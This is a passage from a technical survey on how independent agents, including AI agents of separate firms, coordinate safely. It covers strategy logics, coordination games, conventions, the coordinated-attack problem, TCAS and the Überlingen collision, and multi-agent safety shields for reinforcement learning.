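With more than two agents, information is ordered if the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below it. Berthon and colleagues show that the ranking may change during the run and may even be absent for a time. Two firms that each see only their own logs meet none of these restrictions by default. Ordered information is probably the easiest to arrange, since only one firm has to disclose its observations. The same one-way disclosure made a safe plan possible in the crash example.

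*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) extends the results on ordered information to a more expressive logic. This logic lets a checker also decide whether agents with separate goals have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2021) address models in which information need not be ordered. Their tool looks for parts of the model where it can decide parts of the formula, then combines the answers into an approximate check of the whole.

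Research on planning has reached similar conclusions about teams that want the best average result rather than certainty. The standard model, the DEC-POMDP, gives each agent its own partial observations and the team a shared reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that solving the problem may take doubly exponential time in practice. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

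Planning is easier if the agents affect each other less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete under two conditions: each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its own observations, and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. The database agents meet these conditions, because each one controls and observes its own copy and they share only the goal. All these results assume that a planner works out every agent's part in advance.

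### When agents know each other's plans

An agent may also know something about its partner's strategy. Most logics assume either that no agent knows any other's strategy or that all strategies are common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows anything in between. Its model includes a list of who knows what, in which *ba* means that *b* knows *a*'s strategy, and *aba* means that *a* knows that *b* knows this.

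They illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try to play them in order. Player *a* can see that *b* holds a 1 and *c* holds a 2. Telling *b* about the 1 gets one card played. A bolder move is to tell *c* about the 2 and let *b* work out that it must hold the 1, which gets two cards played for a single hint. Suppose that *a*'s strategy is to make the bold move whenever *b* holds a 1, and otherwise to tell *b* that it has no 1. The result depends on what the players know:

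- If *b* doesn't know *a*'s strategy, the hint to *c* tells *b* nothing about its own card.
- If *b* knows *a*'s strategy, it can infer that it holds a 1. But if *a* doesn't know that *b* knows, *a* cannot be sure that the hint will work.
- If *a* also knows that *b* knows, *a* can safely make the move.

The same kind of knowledge would solve goal 3 in the 2007 examples. If Q knows that P will do A exactly when F is true, P's action reveals whether F is true. P could publish this strategy long before either agent faces the choice, and before knowing whether F will be true. Knowing each other's strategies would not help the two robots that both mistake position 0 for position 2, since each already predicts the other's action correctly.

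Some goals require common knowledge, which means that every agent knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the consensus problem, two agents must agree on one of their starting values, 0 or 1, and agreement means that the chosen value is common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider a case where the agents have reliably exchanged their values, and agent *a* then picks the smaller one without announcing it. They prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if *a*'s strategy is common knowledge.

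The database agents can coordinate with much less knowledge. If agent 1 will update tonight whatever happens and agent 2 knows this, agent 2 stays online and nothing goes wrong. Agent 1 doesn't need to know that agent 2 knows, unless agent 1 would otherwise hold back. In that case, agent 2 must also know that agent 1 has this assurance, or it cannot count on the update, and the layers of required knowledge start to build up as they do for the two generals. A firm that announces its agent's plan should therefore commit the agent to following it without waiting for confirmation.

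A checker can decide what agents know in this model if the formula doesn't include common knowledge, because only a limited number of layers affect the answer in that case. Whether it can decide formulas with common knowledge is an open question. The decidable language can describe what happens after any fixed number of steps, but it has no operator for "always", so it cannot express that a safety property holds throughout an unlimited run.

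## Settling which safe plan to follow when several remain

When the database agents need exactly one update, elimination leaves two good plans that fail if the agents mix them. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) studies the general form of this problem, called a win-lose coordination game. Each player makes one choice, and the combination of choices determines whether they all win or all lose. The players know the whole game and want to win, but they have never been in contact and share no conventions.

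### What reasoning alone can solve

A rule of reasoning solves a game if the players win whenever they all follow it, whichever of the permitted choices each one makes. Goranko and colleagues compare rules by the games they solve:

| Rule | What each player does | A game it solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic individual rationality | Takes a sure choice if there is one, otherwise avoids hopeless ones | The payment that both agents must approve |
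| Basic collective rationality | Does the same after ruling out everyone's hopeless choices | Any two-player game that passes Hawke's test |
| Optimal choices | Takes a choice that works whenever any of its others would, otherwise avoids hopeless ones | The robbers' game, below |
| Repeated elimination | Drops dominated choices round by round | The backup key that works for two hours |
| Avoiding bad symmetries | Avoids choices whose mirror images may clash | The server game, below |

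Each rule down to repeated elimination solves everything the rules above it solve, and more. The optimal-choices rule improves on Hawke's test only with three or more players. It also requires less of them, because they can apply it without predicting how anyone else reasons.

The robbers' game shows what settling on one plan adds. Three robbers want to steal a cake from a bakery. They can enter by the front door, which takes a crowbar, or by the dark basement, which takes a lantern. Either way, they need a ladder to reach the cake. Casper has the crowbar, Jesper the ladder and Jonathan the lantern. A constable scatters them before they have agreed on an entrance, so each must choose one alone.

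| | Jesper at the front door | Jesper at the basement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casper front, Jonathan front | ✓ | ✗ |
| Casper front, Jonathan basement | ✓ | ✓ |
| Casper basement, Jonathan front | ✗ | ✗ |
| Casper basement, Jonathan basement | ✗ | ✓ |

No robber has a sure choice or a hopeless one, so the first two rules don't help. Casper's crowbar is useless at the basement. If he goes there, the robbers win only if both of the others go there too, and in that case they would win without him. His best choice is therefore the front door, and Jonathan's is the basement for the same reason. Jesper has no best choice, but he doesn't need one, because he will find a useful partner at either entrance.

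The robbers succeed without agreeing on a plan. Casper does his part of one plan, Jonathan does his part of the other, and the mixture works. Having several safe plans is a problem only if some mixture of them is unsafe, so a designer should check the mixtures.

### Why symmetry defeats reasoning

Agents can sometimes use symmetry to coordinate. Suppose agent 1 sends a backup to one of three servers, and agent 2 must open one port on the same server in advance. Server A has one port, while B and C have two each. No choice dominates another. But B and C are interchangeable, so any reason to pick B is an equally good reason to pick C, and the agents might end up at different servers. No other server is interchangeable with A, so both agents should pick A.

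The same kind of reasoning solves the key example in one step instead of two rounds. The game looks the same if the agents swap roles and the clock runs backwards, so a reason for agent 1 to send the key at time 1 is also a reason for agent 2 to try it at time 3, and that combination fails. Sending at time 3 is likewise paired with trying at time 1, which also fails. Only sending at time 2 is paired with an action that works, trying at time 2. This argument needs fewer layers of belief than repeated elimination, but it assumes that both agents ignore labels and reason in the same way.

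In other games, symmetry rules out every solution. Goranko and colleagues call two choices structurally equivalent if renaming the players and choices can turn one into the other without changing which combinations win. A player that ignores names cannot treat equivalent choices differently. A winning combination has a bad symmetry if it can produce a losing one when each player switches to a choice of its own that is equivalent to one in the combination.

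Goranko and colleagues prove that if every winning combination has a bad symmetry, no reasoning that ignores names can guarantee a win. A method that guaranteed one would have to permit at least one winning combination. Because it ignores names, it would also have to permit all the equivalent choices, and some combination of those loses. Conversely, one method solves every game in which some winning combination has no bad symmetry, although it relies on arbitrary steps that nobody would call purely rational.

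The database agents are in the bad case. Swapping the two agents turns one good plan into the other, so any reason for agent 1 to update is also a reason for agent 2 to update. They need something that distinguishes the agents. Names for the actions don't help, because if both agents favour "update", they take down both copies. Names would help the two generals, who both attack at dawn and win if they both favour the earlier time.

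More sophisticated reasoning may even recreate the problem at a higher level. In one of the paper's games, each player has three choices. One wins only with a single choice of the partner's, and the other two each win with either of two other choices of the partner's. A player might favour one of those two because the odds look better, or the first because it is unique. The players win only if both reason the same way, and two developers could easily build agents that reason differently.

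### Choosing at random

Agents that cannot break a tie by reasoning can toss a coin. The two database agents then succeed on only half of nights, and the odds get worse as the group grows. If exactly one of *n* agents must act, and each acts independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of success is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is greatest at *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Agents | Exactly one acts | None acts | Two or more act |
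| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

The chance of success falls towards 1/*e*, or about 0.37. No choice of *p* can do better unless something distinguishes the agents.

If a failed attempt is harmless, the agents can try again. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, work out how quickly two players can match when they can see each other's past choices. With two options that look alike, the best method takes two rounds on average, and no method guarantees a match in any fixed number of rounds. With three options, the players can guarantee a match by the second round, because if their first picks differ, both can switch to the option neither picked. Five options take at most three rounds and seven take at most four, but an even number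 of options never allows a guarantee.

This doesn't help the database agents, which have only two good plans and may suffer an outage while they search for one. If they each toss a coin every night to decide whether to update, until exactly one of them does, the chance of a double outage before the first success is one in three. If each updates with probability 0.1 instead, that chance falls to about 5%, but the first success takes between five and six nights on average.

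### Options that stand out

People often do better than chance in such games. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that they look for a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to expect it. For example, friends who lose each other in a city might all go to the main railway station. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match an unseen partner. Of the 42 who answered, 36 chose heads.

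Two people drawn from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins, but this is still far from a guarantee. For a pair to match 99% of the time, about 99.5% of people would have to choose the same side. Larger groups need even more uniformity. If ten people each chose heads as often as Schelling's respondents did, all ten would choose it only about 21% of the time.

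A game may also have too many focal points. The database agents would need one that picks out an agent, such as the firm whose name comes first in the alphabet, the larger firm or the firm with the older copy, but these may pick out different agents. Kuusisto and Rönnholm describe a similar case in a game with five options. After two failed rounds, three of the options stand out because the players have already touched them in different ways, but the players still need a rule for choosing among the three. Designers also can't assume that language models find the same options salient as people do, so they need to test this.

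### Conventions

A convention settles in advance which safe plan the agents will follow. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation. Nearly everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Another regularity would have served as well if everyone had followed it, and all of this is common knowledge. Driving on the right is an example. A convention can grow out of habit, without anyone proposing it.

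The two firms can turn the schedule of even and odd nights into a convention. At 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), both agents read the date in UTC. Agent 1 updates if the date is even, and agent 2 updates if it is odd. Agent 2 updates on two nights in a row at the end of a 31-day month, which does no harm. The rule has to name a time zone because if agent 1 reads the 4th while agent 2 still reads the 3rd, both agents update and both copies go down.

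Each night, the rule gives the agents a stricter goal that passes Hawke's test, such as "agent 1 updates and agent 2 stays online". If both firms build their agents to follow the rule unconditionally, the agents don't need to know anything about each other.

One convention can cover every game. Goranko and colleagues point out that players would always win if they had agreed to list the winning combinations in alphabetical order and take the first. With agent 1's action written first, "stay online, update" comes before "update, stay online", so agent 2 does the update. But the agents must use the same names for the actions and write them in the same order. If firm 1 calls updating "go offline" and staying online "remain up", its list starts with the plan in which agent 1 updates. Agent 2 still follows the original list, so both agents will update.

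Agents that follow conflicting conventions do worse than agents that follow none. Two database agents that choose by coin toss succeed half the time, but if they follow opposite rotas they fail every night. The simulated drivers trained on different national rules had the same problem.

### What messages can settle

Two firms that have no convention could let their agents talk, which works well over a reliable channel. Over an unreliable one, the agents cannot achieve some goals however many messages they send. The best-known example is the generals' problem, also called the coordinated-attack problem, in which messengers may fail to arrive and neither general is allowed to attack alone.

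Suppose some procedure leads to a simultaneous attack after an exchange of messages. The general who sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must attack even if the message never came, because otherwise the first would attack alone. The last message therefore made no difference. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages are left. The generals would then have to attack without hearing from each other at all.

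In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that an unreliable channel can never make it common knowledge that a message has arrived, because each confirmation would need confirming. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that any correct procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

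The theorem assumes that the generals have no plan to attack before they start exchanging messages. It doesn't apply to two generals who agreed last week to attack at dawn on Tuesday, or to the calendar rule. So firms can agree on a convention over a reliable channel while they design their agents, even if the agents will later have only an unreliable channel.

Agents can still use unreliable messages to achieve weaker goals, such as coordinating with high probability. For this goal, common *p*-belief replaces common knowledge. There is common *p*-belief in a fact when everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns at least that probability to everyone doing so, and so on without end. A single message that has a 99% chance of arriving and needs no reply creates common 0.99-belief in its content if it arrives, because the receiver has read it, the sender is 99% sure of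 that, and the receiver knows how sure the sender is.

How high *p* must be depends on the cost of acting alone. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, study a game in which joint action pays *a* if conditions are right, holding back pays *c*, and acting alone pays *b*. They analyse a strategy of acting only when common belief that conditions are right reaches the threshold

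*p*\* = (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

If success is worth 1, holding back is worth 0 and acting alone is worth −99, the threshold is 0.99. If acting alone is worth −999, the threshold rises to 0.999. Krafft and colleagues also find that common p-belief explains people's decisions in an earlier coordination experiment better than three alternative models, so it may be useful for teams that include people.

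Another option is to choose a plan in which a lost message delays the work without making it unsafe. Suppose agent 1 normally does the nightly update but sometimes has to skip its turn. On those nights it stays online and tells agent 2 to update instead. Agent 2 updates only if it receives the message. If the message gets lost, both copies stay online and the update waits until the next night. This works because agent 1 stays online whether or not it gets a reply, so neither agent needs to know that the other is ready. Some rules go further and keep a group safe without any agreement on a plan.

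### How aircraft decide which one climbs

The crews of two airliners on course to collide at the same altitude have seconds to settle which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Either plan is safe, but the aircraft may still collide if both climb or both descend. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control on the ground, advises each crew what to do.

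The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the procedure in a booklet on TCAS II, the version that gives this advice. The system tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that answer radar signals. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. It first warns the crew of traffic and then, if necessary, advises a vertical manoeuvre.

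To keep their manoeuvres complementary, both aircraft send a message once a second for as long as the advice lasts. A system that has chosen to climb sends a message restricting the other to descending. Before choosing a direction, each system checks whether it has already received such a message. If it has, it normally picks the direction opposite to the other aircraft's. If not, it chooses based on the positions and speeds of the aircraft.

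In most encounters, one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other, which breaks the symmetry. If both detect it at once and choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This rule is a convention in Lewis's sense, because a higher address doesn't make an aircraft better suited to reversing. It works because the two addresses differ.

The coordinated-attack theorem doesn't apply to the aircraft because they don't have to act simultaneously or wait for confirmation. Each starts its own manoeuvre, and the repeated messages give several chances to correct a clash. This still doesn't strictly guarantee safety. Safety studies that the FAA cites estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, but would also cause a few. TCAS relies on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately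 and not manoeuvring against the advice, and on pilots responding as expected. It offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich, where a single controller was covering two workstations during maintenance. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

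| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend, and TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
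| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, since one advised a climb and the other a descent. According to the BFU, the controller's plan would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would then have stayed level. But the Tupolev crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, because the system did not send its advice to the ground automatically.

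The crews lacked a shared convention about whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. The training programme of the Boeing's operator drew on an FAA circular that the BFU considers unambiguous. The Tupolev's operations manual described following air traffic control instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules left pilots room for judgement, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

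Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The FAA's booklet gives US pilots the same rule and tells controllers not to contradict TCAS once a crew has reported following its advice. The lesson for anyone who connects AI agents to more than one source of instructions is to rank those sources in the same order for every agent. A tie-break between the agents won't help if one of them is following another source.

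Engineers also changed TCAS to better handle encounters in which one crew departs from the plan. The earlier version could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but it handled some cases badly when both aircraft were climbing or descending close together. Version 7.1, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated for the FAA, detects this pattern and can reverse the advice given to the crew that has been following it. It allows only one reversal based on the aircraft's motion in a coordinated encounter, so a crew that first ignores the advice and then changes its mind can still defeat this safeguard. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, has since introduced provisions for a newer system called ACAS X, with a planned start date of 3 November 2022.

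## Giving each agent a rule that keeps the group safe

A safety rule can leave agents more freedom than a convention such as the calendar rule, which tells each agent exactly what to do. For example, if agent 2 must always keep its copy online, agent 1 is free to update or not, and the two copies are never offline together. This works without agent 1 predicting when agent 2 will act or agent 2 knowing anything about agent 1.

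### The permitted-sets condition

To design safety this way, give each agent a non-empty set of permitted actions in every state. The group stays safe if two conditions hold:

- Every combination that takes one action from each set leads only to safe states.
- Each of those states again has permitted sets that meet both conditions.

The second condition rules out dead ends, such as the one agent 1 reaches when it serves the queue alone and three jobs are waiting. When both agents follow rules, every state of the queue has permitted sets. The earlier check showed how many jobs the agents must clear in each state, so the rules only have to specify which agent clears a job when two are waiting. They could require agent 1 to clear it and leave agent 2 free.

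Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such a family of sets a rectangle, because the permitted combinations of two agents fill a rectangle in the table of joint actions. Their opening example has the same form as the database game with safety as the only goal. Three of the four combinations are safe, but no rule of this kind permits all three:

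| Rule | Agent 1 may | Agent 2 may | Safe combinations kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit only actions that are safe whatever the other does | Stay online | Stay online | 1 of 3 |
| Agent 2 always stays online | Update or stay online | Stay online | 2 of 3 |
| Agent 1 always stays online | Stay online | Update or stay online | 2 of 3 |

Keeping all three would mean letting both agents update, and then nothing would prevent the fourth combination.

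The condition closely resembles the 2007 definition of joint ability by Ghaderi and colleagues, in which every combination that the agents' reasoning does not rule out must succeed. With a rule, a designer excludes the unwanted actions in advance, so the agents only have to obey the rule and need no shared goal, common knowledge or particular number of rounds of reasoning. A rule can also exclude an action arbitrarily, which reasoning cannot do. The firms can pick the second or third row of the table, as they would pick a convention.

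If the agents can see the full state and a safe joint plan exists, then permitted sets also exist, because the designer can permit each agent only its action in that plan. The remaining question is how much freedom the sets can leave the agents.

Permitted sets chosen for safety don't ensure that anything useful happens. Under the second rule in the table, agent 1 may stay online every night and let the data go stale. But if agent 1 wants the update done and knows agent 2's rule, it now has a way to guarantee both the update and safety.

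### What the rule costs

Suppose four agents share a computing service with a capacity of 100 units, and the service fails if their total use exceeds that. A cap of 25 units for each agent is always safe, because 4 × 25 = 100. But when only one agent is active, it can use only 25 units, and the other 75 go unused.

The average loss depends on how demand varies. Suppose each agent is active with probability 0.2 each hour, independently of the others, and wants 50 units when active. Average demand is then 40 units an hour, but the caps let the agents use only 20 on average. A central allocator that could see every request would supply about 38.6. Raising each cap to 50 would meet all demand most of the time, but the service would fail whenever three or more agents were active together, which would happen in 2.7% of hours, or about once every day and a half.

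The agents can recover some of the waste by adjusting their caps. Agent 1 might lower its cap from 25 to 5 and then tell agent 2, which may raise its cap to 45. If the message gets lost, 20 units go unused, but the total still cannot exceed 100. Agent 1 has to lower its cap before agent 2 raises its own, and it cannot take the units back until agent 2 confirms that it has given them up.

The number of safe combinations that a rule forbids can also grow with the number of agents. Suppose a database has ten copies, at least one of which must be online. Of the 1,024 combinations of online and offline copies, 1,023 are safe. A rule that requires one particular copy to stay online allows 512 of them. A rule that permits only actions that are safe whatever the others do allows just one, in which all ten copies stay online and none can go offline for an update.

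An advantage of that last rule is that the group can stay safe even if one agent disobeys. If the rule requires both database agents to stay online and one breaks it, the data remain reachable. If the rule binds only agent 2 and agent 2 breaks it, both copies may go down. For the shared service, suppose no agent is physically able to use more than 40 units. Capping each of the four agents at 20 then keeps the total within 100 even if one ignores its cap, since 40 + 3 × 20 = 100, but the group gets only 80 units when everyone complies. This margin is probably worth having when the agents come from several organisations.

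### Shields that watch several agents at once

A shield enforces a rule while the agents run. It either removes unsafe actions from an agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. When some errors are unacceptable even during learning, the shield has to work from the first attempt.

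ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to groups. Their central shield works in three steps:

1. The designer describes the safety property and a rough model of the environment as two finite automata.
2. A program combines the automata into a game and finds the states from which the group can stay safe, as in the "always safe" check.
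3. At every step, the shield receives the joint action that the agents propose. If that action leads outside those states, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

A central shield allows every safe combination of actions, so it avoids the waste of fixed caps. However, it scales poorly and needs access to every agent. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

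The factored design divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield, which handles only the agents inside it. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If the second shield denies the request, the agent stays where it is. The table compares both designs with a learning method called CQ-learning on four maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Both designs cut collisions to zero on every map.

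| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

These are averages over ten runs. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, presumably because agents that cannot collide have less to learn, and lowered it by less than 1% on the fourth. The factored shield did worse than no shield on two maps. On a larger task with four agents, which the central shield could not handle, agents with factored shields never collided. Unshielded agents collided about 14,400 times in 20,000 training episodes but received more reward.

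ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, a heavier penalty for collisions, with agents that learn independently. No penalty they tried reliably prevented collisions, and on two of the maps, agents facing a high penalty stopped trying to reach their targets.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents getting stuck at the borders between blocks because neighbouring shields don't share information and may reject safe moves. To fix this, the paper lets shields merge and split as agents move. According to a later paper on compositional shielding, the merged shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety for the whole run.

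All these designs also need a component that receives several agents' proposed actions before they take effect. Two firms that cannot observe each other's agents have no such component.

### Shields that need no communication

The remaining option is to split the shield so that each agent carries its own part and acts without consulting the others. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) starts from a central shield and derives a set of permitted actions for each agent. For each state, the method begins with one joint action known to be safe. It then tries adding actions to each agent's set, one at a time, and keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is still safe and each agent can still tell which state its shield should be in next.

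In the database game, the method would start with both agents staying online. It would first add "update" to agent 1's set and keep the addition, because the one new combination this creates is safe. It would then reject adding "update" to agent 2's set, because that would make the double outage possible. If the method tried agent 2 first, it would let agent 2 update instead of agent 1.

Melcer and colleagues report that agents with these shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield in several tasks. In a poster, Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents in a grid world had no collisions during training or evaluation, while unshielded agents had thousands during training. The method rules out some safe combinations whenever the safe ones don't fill a rectangle.

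The 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, point out that most real tasks don't meet this assumption, and address the case where agents observe different things. As with uniform strategies, an agent's permitted set must then be the same in all states the agent cannot tell apart, so the set can contain only actions that are safe in every one of those states.

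Sometimes no action is safe in every state that an agent considers possible. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often this happens. In their setting, two or three agents move towards their targets on a small grid, cannot communicate, and see only nearby cells. Each agent's shield uses past observations to track which states are possible, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The shield fails if no such action exists.

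The researchers compared two shields. The cautious one mostly keeps agents where they are, and the permissive one allows as many safe moves as the method can find. The results below are for a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and agents that choose randomly among their available actions.

| Agents | Cells seen in each direction | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
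| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The collision column alone is misleading. Neither shield let agents collide, but with three agents and a short field of view, the permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. An agent with no safe action still has to do something, and the guarantee no longer covers what it does. For most purposes, a shield that can fail this way does not yet guarantee safety. The obvious fix is to give the agents better information. When three agents could see one cell further, the failure rate fell to 2.2%.

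Agents can sometimes rely on memory instead of observation. In another example from Yang and Yoshida, two agents see nothing, and each agent's shield permits only that agent's part of a three-step script. A model checker found that neither a collision nor a shield failure was possible. As with the rota for the databases, each agent needs to know only how many steps have passed.

All of these shields need someone to supply a model of the environment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead learn the shield, without a given model or safety specification, for cooperating agents that observe everything. This makes shields usable in more settings. But a learned shield can be wrong about situations missing from its training, so without a separate proof it is better evidence of a low failure rate than of guaranteed safety.

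### Promises that rest on other promises

A rule that keeps an agent safe whatever the others do is often too strict to follow, or impossible. Adalat and colleagues study a task in which a runner must pass through two doors. Each door stays open only while another agent stands on a pressure plate, and the safety property is that the runner always has a way back. If the runner's shield has to account for the others stepping off their plates at any moment, it must keep the runner out of the doorways. The shield can let the runner through if the others promise to hold the doors open until the runner reaches the goal.

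This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. Each agent's guarantee can serve as an assumption for the others.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses it to build shields for a column of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and the nine behind it each choose every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Making each car responsible for the gap in front of it works only for the rearmost car. Any other car can be hit from behind, which it cannot prevent, and the collision brings it to a standstill, so it can no longer control the gap ahead.

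The solution is to build the shields from the back of the column to the front. The rearmost car's shield guarantees, without any assumptions, that the car won't hit the one ahead. The proof for the next car's shield can then assume that nothing hits that car from behind, and so on to the front. Each proof uses only guarantees that have already been proved, so the reasoning cannot be circular.

Separate shields are also much faster to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the other eight cars could reuse it.

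The effect of shielding on performance differed between the two case studies. The column of cars was scored on the total distance between cars, where lower is better. The best unshielded learner scored 16,854 and the shielded cars 26,435, about 57% worse. But the best unshielded cars got that score by driving close enough to risk crashing, and most unshielded runs did far worse because of crash penalties. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, shielding did not reduce performance: the shielded agents had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents.

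### When the circle is sound

Many groups cannot be put in order, because two agents may each need the other's promise. Suppose firm 1 shows that copy 1 will stay online if copy 2 does, and firm 2 shows that copy 2 will stay online if copy 1 does. Both statements are also true when both copies go offline, because then neither assumption holds. It would therefore be naive to conclude from the two proofs that either copy will stay online, which is why Brorholt and colleagues require an order.

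The circular argument becomes sound if each promise depends only on what happened the night before, so that no promise supports itself. Suppose both copies are online on the first night, and each firm proves that its copy will be online on any given night if both were online the night before. Then both copies are online on the second night, the third, and every night after that.

This works for guarantees that something bad will never happen, but not for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. For example, if each agent guarantees that it will update its copy once the other has done so, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

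Adalat and colleagues turn this into a method for designing shields. They write one promise per agent, call the whole list a contract, and certify it with two checks:

1. If all the promises hold, the group's safety property holds.
2. From the starting state, each agent has a set of permitted actions such that every combination keeps all the promises, now and at every later step.

The second check covers the whole list at once. It uses the same repeated deletion as the "always safe" check, except that a state survives only if it has suitable permitted sets. Each agent can rely on the others' promises because the check has covered every combination those promises allow. The run starts in a surviving state, and every permitted combination leads to another surviving state, so by induction the promises never fail. The agents don't have to communicate, as long as each can work out its own permitted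 set from what it observes and which contract is in force.

In three of the six tasks that Adalat and colleagues tried, including the one with the doors, no workable shield existed when agents could take only actions that were safe whatever the others did. Contracts provided a workable shield in all three. In the other tasks, contracts improved the reward and brought it closer to what a central controller achieved. They ran each experiment three times, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

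Good contracts are hard to find. The search certified 22 of 12,001 candidates for a column of cars and 16 of 1,369 for a warehouse. Agents also don't always learn best under the most permissive contract. A stricter one removes options that they might otherwise combine badly, much as a stricter goal can restore joint ability.

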